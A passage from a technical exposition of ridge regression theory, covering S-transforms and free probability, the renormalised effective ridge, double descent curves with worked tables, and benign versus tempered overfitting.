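S_{A^½BA^½}(t) = S_A(t) S_B(t).

### The S-transform of the noise

A projection keeps some directions and removes the rest. If it has relative rank a, a fraction a of its eigenvalues are 1 and the others are 0. Then f(λ) = a/(1 + λ), and solving for λ gives

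S(t) = (1 + t)/(a + t).

The white Wishart matrix has

S_W(t) = 1/(1 + (d/n)t).

Atanasov and colleagues derive this formula from the one for projections, by discarding examples and then features from a larger Wishart matrix. A slightly shorter version of their argument starts with a random D × D rotation matrix, where D is far larger than n and d. An n × d block of this matrix looks like a table of independent normal numbers with variance 1/D, so √D times the block can serve as Z. W is then a random projection of relative rank n/D, restricted to d of its D coordinates and multiplied by D/n. Each of these operations has a simple effect on the S-transform:

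1. The projection has S(t) = (1 + t)/(n/D + t).
2. Restricting a randomly oriented matrix to d of its D coordinates replaces t by td/D. (The restriction multiplies the matrix by a second projection, of relative rank d/D, and then averages over d eigenvalues instead of D. The two corrections cancel except for the change in t.)
3. Multiplying a matrix by D/n divides its S-transform by D/n.

Together these give

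S(t) = (1 + td/D)/(1 + (d/n)t),

and the numerator tends to 1 as D grows. The result also agrees with the R-transform found by adding up examples. The two transforms of any matrix satisfy r(g) = 1/S(g r(g)), which here becomes r = 1 + (d/n)g r, and the solution is 1/(1 − (d/n)g).

### The effective ridge again

Let f be the value of f_Σ̂(λ) for the sample covariance at penalty λ, and let κ be the penalty at which the population covariance has the same value, f_Σ(κ) = f. The definition of the S-transform gives

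S_Σ̂(−f) = (1 − f)/(fλ),  S_Σ(−f) = (1 − f)/(fκ).

By the product rule, the first is S_W(−f) times the second. Everything except the penalties cancels, and

κ = λ S_W(−f).

So the noisy matrix at penalty λ has the same f as the clean matrix at penalty κ. A relation like this, where noise changes only the argument of a function, is called a subordination relation.

Now f = df1(κ)/d, so S_W(−f) = 1/(1 − df1(κ)/n), and

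κ = λ/(1 − df1(κ)/n).

This is the leave-one-out equation from Bach. For Σ = I, d = 2n and λ = 1, the earlier solution κ = 2.414 gives f = 1/3.414 = 0.293. The S-transform of the noise is then 1/(1 − 2 × 0.293) = 2.414, which equals κ, as it should when λ = 1.

We used the Wishart formula only in the last step. The relation κ = λS applies to any multiplicative noise that is free of Σ, and Atanasov and colleagues state it in that generality. Suppose, for example, that d > n and we replace the rows of Z by perpendicular vectors of length √d that span the same random subspace. W is then d/n times a random projection of relative rank n/d, and its S-transform is (1 + t)/(1 + (d/n)t). For Σ = I and d = 2n, the results are:

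| Noise W | S-transform | κ at λ = 1 | κ as λ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (W = I) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent normal examples | 1/(1 + 2t) | 2.414 | 1 |
| Perpendicular examples | (1 + t)/(1 + 2t) | 2 | 1 |

Perpendicular examples are less noisy, so they raise the penalty by less. The difference disappears as λ goes to zero because, with noiseless labels, the minimum-norm fit depends on the design only through its row space, which is the same for both designs.

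*Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* has a more practical example. If the examples are correlated with each other, as in a time series, we can write X = K^½ZΣ^½, where K contains the correlations between examples. The effective ridge gains one factor:

κ = λ S_K(−df1(κ)/n)/(1 − df1(κ)/n).

The same paper checks the resulting error curves against simulations in which the correlation between two examples decays exponentially with the time between them. More generally, each independent source of noise contributes a factor to the S-transform, which will matter for random projections.

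### Why only non-crossing terms survive

The product rule gives the average eigenvalue of Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, but computing the test error also requires the matrix itself. Atanasov and colleagues obtain it by expanding in powers of the noise and averaging each term over rotations. In high dimensions most of these terms vanish, and the reason is easiest to see with Gaussian matrices.

Let G and H be independent symmetric matrices whose entries are normal with mean zero and variance 1/d. Written out in full,

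τ(GGHH) = (1/d) Σ G_ij G_jk H_kl H_li,

where the sum runs over all values of i, j, k and l. A term has mean zero unless the two entries of G coincide and the two entries of H coincide. Setting k = i is enough for both, which leaves three free indices and therefore d³ terms. Each has mean 1/d², so with the 1/d in front the total is about 1. The other order is

τ(GHGH) = (1/d) Σ G_ij H_jk G_kl H_li.

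Here G_ij and G_kl coincide only if i and j equal k and l in some order, so at most two indices are free. There are only about d² terms of size 1/d², and the total is of order 1/d.

In a diagram, we write the factors in a row and join the matching ones by arcs. The arcs cross in GHGH but not in GGHH. Each crossing reduces the number of free indices, so only diagrams without crossings remain in the limit. A standard normal variable has fourth moment 3 because there are three ways to pair four factors. One of these pairings has a crossing, so the fourth moment of G, τ(G⁴), tends to 2.

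For ridge regression, set z = −λ. Without noise, the series for Σ(zI − Σ)⁻¹ is

Σ/z + Σ²/z² + Σ³/z³ + …

With noise, copies of W appear between the copies of Σ, and we average over the rotation of W. A diagram without crossings always breaks up into a string of separate blocks with a Σ between neighbouring blocks. Rotational symmetry makes the average of each block a multiple of the identity. Adding up all the possible blocks gives the number 1/S_W, so the series becomes

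Σ/(zS_W) + Σ²/(zS_W)² + Σ³/(zS_W)³ + …

This is the noiseless series with zS_W in place of z, or equivalently with κ = λS_W in place of λ. Summing it gives

Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ ≃ Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹,

the same matrix equivalent as in the leave-one-out argument. With crossing diagrams, the blocks would overlap and the series wouldn't factor in this way.

### A renormalised ridge

Physicists use the same kind of sum to work out how interactions change the mass of a particle. In quantum field theory, the measured mass differs from the mass in the basic equations because fluctuations of the surrounding fields contribute to it. The renormalised mass includes this contribution, so calculations that use it can leave the fluctuations out. Atanasov and colleagues similarly call κ a renormalised ridge because it combines the penalty we choose, λ, with the effect of the random differences between Σ̂ and Σ.

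The analogy helps explain why κ stays positive for the minimum-norm fit when d > n. As λ goes to zero, S_W = 1/(1 − df1(κ)/n) goes to infinity, but the product λS_W stays finite, so all the remaining penalty comes from sampling noise. S_W appears again in the relation between training error and test error.

### Comparing the two routes

Free probability gives the equation for κ in a few lines, and adapting the derivation to a new kind of noise requires only a new S-transform. The leave-one-out argument relies on each example being independent of all the others, so correlated examples would require a different proof.

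The leave-one-out argument gives proofs under explicit moment conditions and doesn't require the noise to be rotationally symmetric. If the entries of Z are random signs, for example, the distribution of W changes under rotation, so its freeness from Σ needs a separate proof. Speicher notes that symmetric random matrices with independent non-Gaussian entries are still asymptotically free of fixed matrices, but he calls the proof for general fixed matrices "annoyingly complicated". Atanasov and colleagues rely on Gaussian universality to handle non-Gaussian entries.

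Freeness also concerns only averages over all d directions, so it can't by itself determine the signal term for a particular θ*. The diagrams are more informative because they give the mean of the whole matrix, but we still need a separate argument to show that the matrix for an individual data set is close to that mean.

Another apparent limitation is that freeness describes a limit, while a real data set has one covariance matrix of a fixed size and no limiting eigenvalue histogram. Speicher and Vargas (2011), in *Free Deterministic Equivalents, Rectangular Random Matrix Models, and Operator-Valued Free Probability Theory*, address this by replacing each random matrix with an infinite-dimensional operator that is exactly free from the fixed matrices, whose eigenvalues they leave unchanged. In ridge regression, df1(κ) is therefore a sum over the d actual eigenvalues of Σ. The approximation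 improves as d grows, even if the eigenvalue histogram of Σ never converges.

Wireless engineers had already been using deterministic equivalents, deriving the equations separately for each problem. Speicher and Vargas report that their free replacement satisfies the same equations in every example they know of. Hayase (2019), in *Cauchy Noise Loss for Stochastic Optimization of Random Matrix Models*, describes Speicher and Vargas's construction as a "lift" of the engineers' method from transforms to operators. He traces it to an approximation by Neu and Speicher for the Anderson model, which physicists use to study disordered materials.

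Some matrices that aren't free in the ordinary sense become free when a larger algebra replaces the scalars. This is the setting of operator-valued free probability. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (Fisher, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it for neural networks with a random first layer.

### A design that is not free

Both routes fail for some simple data. Suppose each example has only one nonzero feature, which is +√d or −√d with equal probability. Half the features are common and half are rare, and each common feature is three times as likely as each rare one to be nonzero. The features are uncorrelated, so Σ is diagonal, with entries 1.5 for the common features and 0.5 for the rare ones.

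Σ̂ is also diagonal, and its entry for each feature is d/n times the number of training examples that use that feature. So Σ and W are both diagonal and commute. Speicher shows that two free matrices A and B can commute only if one of them is a multiple of the identity. If they commute, τ(ABAB) equals τ(A²B²) = τ(A²)τ(B²). Subtracting the free formula for τ(ABAB) from this leaves the variance of A's eigenvalues times the variance of B's, so one of the variances must be zero. Neither variance is zero for Σ and W, so they aren't free.

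With normal features of the same variances, the noise term in the minimum-norm fit's test error diverges as d/n approaches 1. In the one-feature design with n = d, the number of examples that use a given feature is close to a Poisson variable, with mean 1.5 for common features and 0.5 for rare ones, and the noise term is about 0.47σ². It stays finite because the entries of Σ̂ are whole numbers when n = d, so the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is 1. (The fit isn't exact, since two examples with the same feature can have conflicting labels.) The error comes mainly from the signal term. About 22% of the common features and 61% of the rare ones never appear in the training data, and the fit sets their coefficients to zero.

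The leave-one-out argument fails here because it needs every qᵢ to be nearly the same. For n = d, qᵢ is 1/(c + λ), where c is the number of other examples that use the same feature as example i. At λ = 0.1, qᵢ is 10 if no other example uses the feature and 0.91 if one other does. These differences don't shrink as the data set grows, because each input has only one nonzero entry, which leaves nothing to average over. The covariance Σ alone therefore isn't enough to predict the test error, even though the features are uncorrelated and all inputs have the same length.

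## First case: uncorrelated features of equal variance

When the entries of X are independent with mean zero and variance one, Σ = I, and knowing Σ is enough to predict the test error, unlike in the one-feature design. This case gives the simplest double descent curve. Hastie and colleagues prove that the curve holds for entries from any such distribution with slightly more than four finite moments. Below, g denotes d/n and r² denotes ‖θ*‖², the strength of the signal.

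### The curve from one resolvent

When Σ = I, the Σ between the two copies of R in the signal term disappears, and traces with a single R are enough for both terms. The basic equivalent becomes

λR ≃ κ/(1 + κ) · I.

As λ goes to zero, λR tends to Π, the projection onto the directions orthogonal to the training inputs. The signal term is θ*ᵀΠθ*, so it tends to r²κ/(1 + κ). The effective ridge κ tends to 0 when g < 1 and to g − 1 when g > 1, so the signal term is 0 below the threshold and r²(1 − 1/g) above it. For normal features, symmetry gives the same answer. Above the threshold, the training inputs span a uniformly random n-dimensional subspace, which on average contains a fraction n/d of the squared length of θ*, and the fit can't recover the rest.

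The noise term is the derivative

(σ²/n) · d/dλ [λ tr R] ≃ σ²g/(1 + κ)² · dκ/dλ.

Below the threshold, κ is about λ/(1 − g) for small λ, so the slope dκ/dλ is 1/(1 − g). Above it, 1 + κ = g and the slope is g/(g − 1). Adding the two terms gives the whole curve:

excess test error = σ²g/(1 − g) for g < 1,

excess test error = r²(1 − 1/g) + σ²/(g − 1) for g > 1.

This derivation takes n to infinity and then λ to zero. Hastie and colleagues justify swapping the two limits by showing that the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ̂ stay away from zero for every g except 1. In *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design*, Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) call the result the "canonical double descent curve" and use it as the reference for models with quantum features. If all features have variance v instead of 1, the signal term is multiplied by v and the noise term stays the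 same.

For r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the numbers are:

| d/n | Signal term | Noise term | Excess test error | ‖θ̂‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 4.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 3.7 | 0.51 |

The last column comes from a companion formula of Hastie and colleagues for the average squared length of the fitted coefficients. Below the threshold, this average is r² plus the noise term, and above the threshold it is r²/g plus the noise term. In simulations with a small penalty (λ = 0.001), Atanasov and colleagues found excellent agreement with the predicted error.

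### The minimum above the threshold

Predicting zero for every label has an excess error of r², which is 4 here. Below the threshold, least squares does better than this only if g < r²/(r² + σ²) = 0.8. Above the threshold, the minimum-norm fit does better only if r² > σ² and g > r²/(r² − σ²) = 4/3. Predicting zero is therefore better than fitting a model when g is between 0.8 and 4/3.

To find the best size above the threshold, set the derivative of the error to zero:

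r²/g² = σ²/(g − 1)², so 1 − 1/g = σ/r and g = r/(r − σ).

This has a solution with g > 1 only if r > σ. The error there is 2rσ − σ², or r² − (r − σ)². In the example, the minimum is at g = 2 and equals 3. If the noise is at least as strong as the signal, there is no minimum, and the error keeps falling from the peak towards r² without going below it.

The error goes to zero as g does, because there are more and more examples for each coefficient. The minimum, even when it exists, is therefore not the lowest point on the curve. As g increases from zero, the error only rises until the threshold, so the curve has one descent, after the threshold, rather than two.

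Bach objects that changing d also changes the prediction problem. If we instead fix d and add data, as Nakkiran did, we read the curve from right to left. Suppose that d = 1,000, r² = 4 and σ² = 1. The error falls from 4 with no data to 3 at 500 examples, then rises, and does not return to 3 until about 1,333 examples. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) includes simulations of this kind with 512 normal features, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.1, averaged over 30 runs. By the formula, the error should reach its first minimum of 0.53 at about 350 examples and then climb. In the simulations, which used a penalty of 0.00001, the error peaked at 512 examples.

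### Why the error peaks

Below the threshold, the noise term is σ²g times the average of 1/μ over the eigenvalues μ of Σ̂. The histogram of these eigenvalues follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. It extends from μ₋ = (1 − √g)² to μ₊ = (1 + √g)², with density

√((μ₊ − μ)(μ − μ₋)) / (2πgμ).

When g > 1, a fraction 1 − 1/g of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. The fitted coefficients have no component in the corresponding directions, and the noise term is σ² times the average of 1/μ over the nonzero eigenvalues.

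| d/n | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Average of 1/μ over nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0.0024 | 4.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 5.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 17.3 | 0.11 |

The peak occurs because the lower edge of the spectrum touches zero at g = 1, so the fit divides label noise by values close to zero. The largest eigenvalue hardly changes near the threshold. At g = 0.9, about 2% of the eigenvalues are below 0.01, and integrating the density shows that they produce 40% of the noise term. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, likewise attribute the peak for identity covariance to the design matrix losing rank at the threshold. The curve has only one peak because this happens only once.

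For normal features, we can also calculate the average noise term exactly at finite n and d, as Belkin and colleagues do in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. When d ≥ n, the noise term is σ² tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹). The i-th diagonal entry of this inverse is 1/δᵢ², where δᵢ is the distance from the i-th training input to the span of the others. The others span n − 1 dimensions, so δᵢ² is a sum of d − n + 1 squared standard normal numbers. The mean reciprocal of a sum of k such squares is 1/(k − 2) if k > 2, and infinite otherwise. So the average noise term is

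σ²n/(d − n − 1) for d ≥ n + 2,

and it is infinite at d = n and d = n + 1. With 1,000 examples and 1,100 features it is 10.1σ², against 10σ² in the limit. Exchanging n and d gives the formula below the threshold, where the average is also infinite at d = n − 1. Any single data set still has a finite error at these sizes. The average is infinite because an input occasionally lies extremely close to the span of the others.

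### Why the error falls again

When d = 10n, each training input has squared length close to d, and any two inputs are nearly perpendicular. To fit an error ε in one label, the minimum-norm fit adds roughly ε/d times that example's input to the coefficients. This correction has squared length ε²/d and changes each coefficient very little. Together, the n corrections have squared length of about nσ²/d = σ²/g, and they add the same amount to the test error because Σ = I. The exact value, σ²/(g − 1), is slightly larger because the inputs aren't exactly perpendicular.

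*Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) shows that the least error that noise can cause in an interpolating fit decays to zero as the number of features grows, but that the signal also "bleeds" into features that happen to resemble the relevant ones on the training data. Suppose that only the first feature matters, with coefficient 2. At d = 10n the minimum-norm fit gives it a coefficient of about 0.2, and this shortfall adds 1.8² = 3.24 to the error. The signal that leaks into the other features adds another 0.36, which brings the total to 3.6, the signal term in the table. Noise adds only 0.11 at this size, but the fit has lost most of the signal.

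### Leaving features out

So far, every model has contained all the relevant features, however small it was. This is why there was no first descent. In the first of the two models of Belkin and colleagues, the label depends on D independent standard normal features and the fit uses only d of them. Let u² be the sum of squared coefficients of the omitted features. Since these features are independent of the included ones, their contribution to the labels acts as extra noise of variance u². It also adds u² to the test error directly, because the model can't predict it. The average excess test error is exactly

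u² + (u² + σ²) · d/(n − d − 1) for d ≤ n − 2,

u² + (r² − u²)(1 − n/d) + (u² + σ²) · n/(d − n − 1) for d ≥ n + 2,

and infinite in between.

The shape of the curve now depends on the order in which we add features. Belkin and colleagues compare random subsets with a "prescient" order that starts with the largest coefficients, an idea from a 1983 paper by Breiman and Freedman. For D = 100, n = 40, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, with the j-th squared coefficient proportional to 1/j² in the prescient order, the formula gives:

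| Features used | Random subset | Largest coefficients first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 1.36 | 0.08 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 1.90 |
| 42 | 25.4 | 1.99 |
| 60 | 1.53 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

With random subsets, the error rises from the first feature onwards. Adding one feature removes on average a fraction 1/(D − d) of the remaining omitted signal. But it also uses up one of the n − d − 1 spare examples in the denominator, which is a larger fraction when D > n. After the peak the error falls steadily, and the best choice is to use all 100 features, provided that

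r²/σ² > D/(D − n − 1).

This is the condition for the full model to beat predicting zero. In the example it requires a ratio above 1.69, and the actual ratio is 25. If we know which features matter, the best model has 14 features, which puts it below the threshold, and an eighth of the full model's error. Belkin and colleagues conclude that using every available feature makes sense when features are plentiful and individually weak, as in image and speech recognition, but not when scientists understand the problem well enough to select them.

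The misspecified model of Hastie and colleagues is the large-dimensional version. The observed features carry a share c of the signal, and any number of unobserved features, even infinitely many, carry the rest. The formulas are the same in the limit, with u² = r²(1 − c). To describe how larger models capture more of the signal, Hastie and colleagues let the missing share decay as

1 − c = (1 + g)^(−a).

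A large exponent a means that a few features carry most of the signal. For a very small model, the error relative to r² is about 1 − ag + (1 + σ²/r²)g, because the missing signal shrinks at rate a while the noise term grows at rate 1 + σ²/r². The error therefore falls from its zero-feature value at first only if a > 1 + σ²/r². Hastie and colleagues prove that otherwise no model below the threshold beats predicting zero. If r² > σ² as well, some model above the threshold does, so the lowest error is in the overparameterised regime.

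That lowest error may be only slightly better than the error from predicting zero. For r² = 4, σ² = 1 and a = 1, it is 3.74, at nearly six features per example, while predicting zero gives 4. Above the threshold, a smaller share c always increases the error, so the bound r² − (r − σ)² from the fully specified model still holds. For these values of r² and σ², the bound is 3, whatever the value of a. With a = 5, the best model is below the threshold, with 0.38 features per example and an error of 1.90.

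Belkin and colleagues' second model replaces normal features with waves. The possible inputs are D equally spaced points on a circle, the features are the D discrete Fourier waves, and the fit uses a random selection of these waves. Belkin and colleagues analysed only noiseless labels and d > n. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, add label noise and the regime below the threshold. They also correct the earlier paper's claim that every submatrix of the Fourier matrix has the largest possible rank. For D = 4, the first and third rows and columns form a 2 × 2 block of identical entries, which has rank 1. Their own derivation does not need the claim.

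In this model, the test error can fall twice as d grows, even with random subsets. Without noise, Xu and colleagues find a first descent whenever n > D/2. If n = 0.8D and r² = 1, for example, the error falls from 1 to 0.8 at d = 0.4D, diverges at d = 0.8D and drops to 0.2 when the fit uses every wave. When n is close to D, the columns of the design are nearly perpendicular, so the omitted waves interfere less with the estimated coefficients than omitted normally distributed features would. With noise, they report that the better regime depends on both the noise level and n/D. Subtracting one regime's minimum error from the other's gives a simpler rule. For any n < D, using all the waves is best if the signal is stronger than the noise, and using none is best otherwise.

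## Second case: correlated features, and when fitting noise does little harm

Correlations and unequal variances don't change the curve below the threshold. As λ goes to zero with d < n, κ also goes to zero, every fraction s/(s + κ) goes to 1, and df2 goes to d. The signal term vanishes and the noise term becomes σ²d/(n − d), whatever Σ and θ* are. Above the threshold the curve depends on both, and for some covariances a model can fit noisy labels exactly with almost no increase in test error.

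### The general formula

Write A for the amplification factor 1/(1 − df2/n) and θᵢ for vᵢ·θ*, the true coefficient along the i-th eigenvector. The formulas from the leave-one-out argument are then

signal term ≈ A κ² Σᵢ sᵢθᵢ²/(sᵢ + κ)²,

noise term ≈ A σ² df2/n = σ² df2/(n − df2).

Adding the noise σ² in new labels gives a compact formula for the total test error:

total test error ≈ A (κ² Σᵢ sᵢθᵢ²/(sᵢ + κ)² + σ²).

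When d > n, an exact fit reproduces every noisy label, so its prediction at each training input differs from the noiseless value by exactly the noise. Its error there has no signal term and a noise term of σ². On new inputs, the larger penalty κ reduces the noise term to σ²df2/n, but the amplification factor then increases it. If df2 is below n/2, the noise term is still smaller on new inputs than at the training inputs.

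### Recovered fractions in the ridgeless limit

For the minimum-norm fit with d > n, df1(κ) = n, so the recovered fractions sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ) add up to n. Since df2 is the sum of their squares, the noise term depends on how evenly this total is spread. If about n directions have fractions near 1 and the rest have fractions near 0, df2 is close to n and the error is huge. If most of the total comes from a very large number of tiny fractions, df2 is far below n. Identity covariance with d = 2n falls between these cases, since every fraction is 1/2, which makes df2 equal to n/2 and A equal to 2.

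Bach uses this comparison to decide when fitting without a penalty makes statistical sense. When df2 stays a constant fraction of n, overfitting isn't catastrophic, but the noise term remains proportional to σ² however large n gets. The noise term can vanish only if df2 becomes much smaller than n.

### Strong directions and weak directions

Suppose that 0.1n directions have variance 100 and carry all the signal, while another 100n directions have variance 0.01 and are useless. The equation df1(κ) = n, divided by n, is

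10/(100 + κ) + 1/(0.01 + κ) = 1,

and its solution is κ ≈ 1.10. The fit recovers 98.9% of each coefficient along the strong directions and 0.9% along the weak ones. The weak directions make up 90% of df1 because there are so many of them, but squaring their tiny fractions leaves almost nothing: df2/n is 0.098 + 0.008 = 0.106. The amplification factor is therefore 1.119 and the noise term is 0.119σ². The signal term is 0.013% of the signal's variance.

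Ordinary least squares on the useful directions alone would have a noise term of 0.1σ²/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.111σ², but it requires knowing those directions in advance. The interpolator doesn't require this, and its noise term is only 0.007σ² higher even though it fits every noisy label exactly.

To see why, split each training input into a strong part and a weak part. The weak part has squared length of about 100n × 0.01 = n, while the product of two different weak parts is only about 0.1√n. The weak directions therefore add roughly nI to the matrix XXᵀ. Ridge regression has the equivalent form

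θ̂_λ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y,

so the weak directions act on the strong ones like a ridge penalty with λ = 1. They also absorb whatever the strong directions leave unexplained. To fit a leftover error ε in one label, the interpolator adds about ε/n times that example's weak part to the coefficients. This correction has squared length ε²/n, and it lies along directions of variance 0.01, so it adds only 0.01ε²/n to the test error. Over all n examples this comes to roughly 0.01σ², and the exact formula gives 0.009σ².

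The number of weak directions matters a great deal. The next table keeps their total variance at n and divides it among more and more of them:

| Weak directions | Variance of each | κ | df2/n | Noise term | Share of signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1 | 0.11 | 0.910 | 10.1σ² | 0.001% |
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.504 | 1.02σ² | 0.007% |
| 10n | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.179 | 0.218σ² | 0.012% |
| 100n | 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.106 | 0.119σ² | 0.013% |
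| infinitely many | → 0 | 1.11 | 0.098 | 0.108σ² | 0.013% |

The first row, with d = 1.1n, is close to the threshold, and its noise term is nearly the same as for identity covariance at that size. In the last row, the noise term is slightly lower than for least squares on the useful directions, because the implicit penalty shrinks the strong coefficients a little.

### Where the signal lies

These results depend on the signal lying along the strong directions. If it lies along the weak ones, the signal term is 110% of the signal's variance, so even without label noise the fit is worse than predicting zero.

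A third possibility is that θ* has no special relation to Σ, which Hastie and colleagues call the equidistributed case. Each θᵢ² is then r²/d on average, where r² = ‖θ*‖². The sum of sκ²/(s + κ)² over the eigenvalues is κ(df1 − df2), which equals κ(n − df2) for an exact fit. The amplification factor cancels, leaving

signal term ≈ r²κn/d.

The signal's total variance is r² tr(Σ)/d, so the fit loses a share nκ/tr(Σ) of it. In the two-level example this share is 10%, and nearly all of the loss comes from the weak directions. Bach's bound on κ implies that the share is at most 1 − n/d, its value for identity covariance, so for randomly oriented coefficients unequal eigenvalues can only reduce it.

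Strong alignment arises naturally when many features measure a few hidden causes. In Hastie and colleagues' latent space model, the label is a linear function of m hidden variables z plus noise, and each observed feature is a noisy measurement,

x_j = w_j·z + u_j,

where w_j is a fixed list of m weights and u_j is independent noise of variance one. If every w_j has length one and together they cover the hidden variables evenly, Σ has m eigenvalues equal to 1 + d/m and the rest equal to 1. The best coefficients lie entirely along the m strong directions. As d grows, these directions become stronger, because the measurement noise averages out over more features.

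Hastie and colleagues simulated this model with m = 20 and n = 400, among other settings. For hidden coefficients of squared length 1 and label noise of variance 0.25, their formulas give:

| d/n | Total test error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.648 |
| 0.25 | 0.556 |
| 0.9 | 3.03 |
| 2 | 0.563 |
| 10 | 0.298 |
| 100 | 0.267 |
| limit | 0.264 |

No predictor can have an error below 0.25, and least squares on the hidden variables themselves would have an error of 0.263. The curve descends twice, and this time the second descent goes much lower than the first. The best model has as many features as possible. Bach's objection to most linear regression curves doesn't apply here, because the labels depend only on z, so adding features leaves the prediction task unchanged.

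### The benign overfitting theorem

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked when the excess error of an interpolator goes to zero even though the labels are noisy. Their answer uses two effective ranks of the directions that remain after removing the k strongest. With the eigenvalues in decreasing order,

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} sᵢ)/s_{k+1},  R_k = (Σ_{i>k} sᵢ)²/Σ_{i>k} sᵢ².

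If the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, both ranks are simply the number of directions left. Otherwise both are smaller, and R_k is at least as large as r_k. Let k* be the smallest k with r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant above 1. The theorem has two cases:

- If k* is at least a certain constant fraction of n, the average excess error is at least a constant times σ².
- Otherwise, up to constant factors, the noise contributes σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}), and with high probability the signal contributes at most ‖θ*‖² s₁ times the larger of √(r₀/n) and r₀/n.

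The constants depend on how heavy the features' tails are, and the upper bounds contain a factor or term that grows with the confidence level. The theorem, unlike a proportional-limit formula, holds at finite n and for any d, including infinite d.

We can translate the ranks into κ, df1 and df2. Since df1(κ) = n, the recovered fractions beyond the first k add up to at most n. Each of them is at least sᵢ/(s_{k+1} + κ), so

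κ ≥ s_{k+1}(r_k/n − 1).

The condition r_k ≥ bn therefore puts every eigenvalue after the first k below κ/(b − 1). If the first k eigenvalues are also well above κ and the rest well below it, then df1 is about k + (Σ_{i>k} sᵢ)/κ. Setting this equal to n gives κ ≈ (Σ_{i>k} sᵢ)/(n − k), and therefore

df2/n ≈ k/n + (1 − k/n)² n/R_k.

The first term is the usual error from estimating k coefficients. The second is the error from fitting the remaining noise with the weak directions, and it is small when their effective number R_k is much larger than n. In the two-level example, k* is 0.1n for any b up to 100, and R_{k*} is 100n. The theorem's expression is then 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, close to the exact noise term of 0.119.

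The theorem's signal bound is much looser. In the example r₀ is only 0.11n, but √0.11 is 0.33, so the bound can't rule out losing a third of the signal, when the actual loss is 0.013%. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, replaced it with a bound that treats strong and weak directions separately. Without a ridge penalty, and up to constant factors, it is

Σ_{i>k} sᵢθᵢ² + ((Σ_{i>k} sᵢ)/n)² Σ_{i≤k} θᵢ²/sᵢ.

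The first sum treats all signal in the weak directions as lost. The second approximates the exact formula, κ²sθ²/(s + κ)², when s is much larger than κ. For the example it gives 0.01%. Tsigler and Bartlett also prove matching lower bounds, averaged over random signs of the true coefficients. Their upper bound doesn't require independent feature coordinates, but it does require the eigenvalues of the weak part of XXᵀ to be similar in size. In the example these range from about 0.81n to 1.21n.

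### Which covariances qualify

Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariances benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all go to zero. With the largest eigenvalue fixed at 1, the first condition requires the total variance to be small compared with n, so the eigenvalues can't decay too slowly. The other two rule out decay that is too fast. For one fixed covariance in infinitely many dimensions, the conditions allow only a narrow range of decay rates. Eigenvalues proportional to 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), for example, are benign only if α = 1 and β > 1.

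Finite dimensions allow many more benign cases. One example has exponentially decaying eigenvalues, with independent noise of small variance ε added to each of the d features. Overfitting is benign here when d/n goes to infinity, the total added variance εd is small compared with n, and εd is not exponentially small in n. The last condition is needed because the decaying eigenvalues take roughly ln(n/(εd)) steps to fall to κ. If εd is exponentially small in n, the number of steps is proportional to n, so the fit estimates that many coefficients from noisy labels before it reaches the weak directions.

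Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, separate the harm done by overfitting from the difficulty of the task by dividing the interpolator's total test error by that of the best ridge fit. They show that this ratio is at most the value of A at λ = 0. In the formula for the total test error, A multiplies a bracket that is smallest at λ = 0, because κ is smallest there. Since A is never below 1, every ridge fit's error is at least the bracket's value at λ = 0, which equals the interpolator's error divided by A at λ = 0.

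The bound does not depend on the true coefficients. In the two-level example, the best ridge penalty could reduce the total test error by at most 11%, even if all the signal were in the weak directions and every linear fit predicted badly. If there is no signal, the best fit predicts zero and the ratio is exactly A. Zhou and colleagues assume the error formula, so its approximations carry over to their bounds. Under that assumption, they prove that A goes to 1 if and only if k/n and n/R_k go to zero, where k is the first value with k + r_k ≥ n. This is essentially Bartlett and colleagues' condition without the requirement on r₀, which concerns the signal.

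*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) calls overfitting tempered when it falls between benign and catastrophic, meaning that noisy labels cause an excess error that is neither zero nor infinite in the limit. In the paper's experiments, neural networks trained until they interpolate are tempered, while those stopped early are benign. Linear regression with identity covariance and a fixed d/n above 1 is also tempered. So is the two-level example, because its excess error of 0.119σ² does not shrink when the number of directions in each group grows in proportion to n.

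### Accuracy when the error is small

A formula for benign overfitting must be unusually accurate, because the quantity it predicts goes to zero. Hastie and colleagues bound the difference between the actual and predicted terms by a constant times n^(−1/7). At n = 1,000 this is 0.37 times the constant, far too coarse to confirm a signal loss of 0.013%. The bounds of Bartlett and colleagues shrink with the error, but they leave constant factors unspecified.

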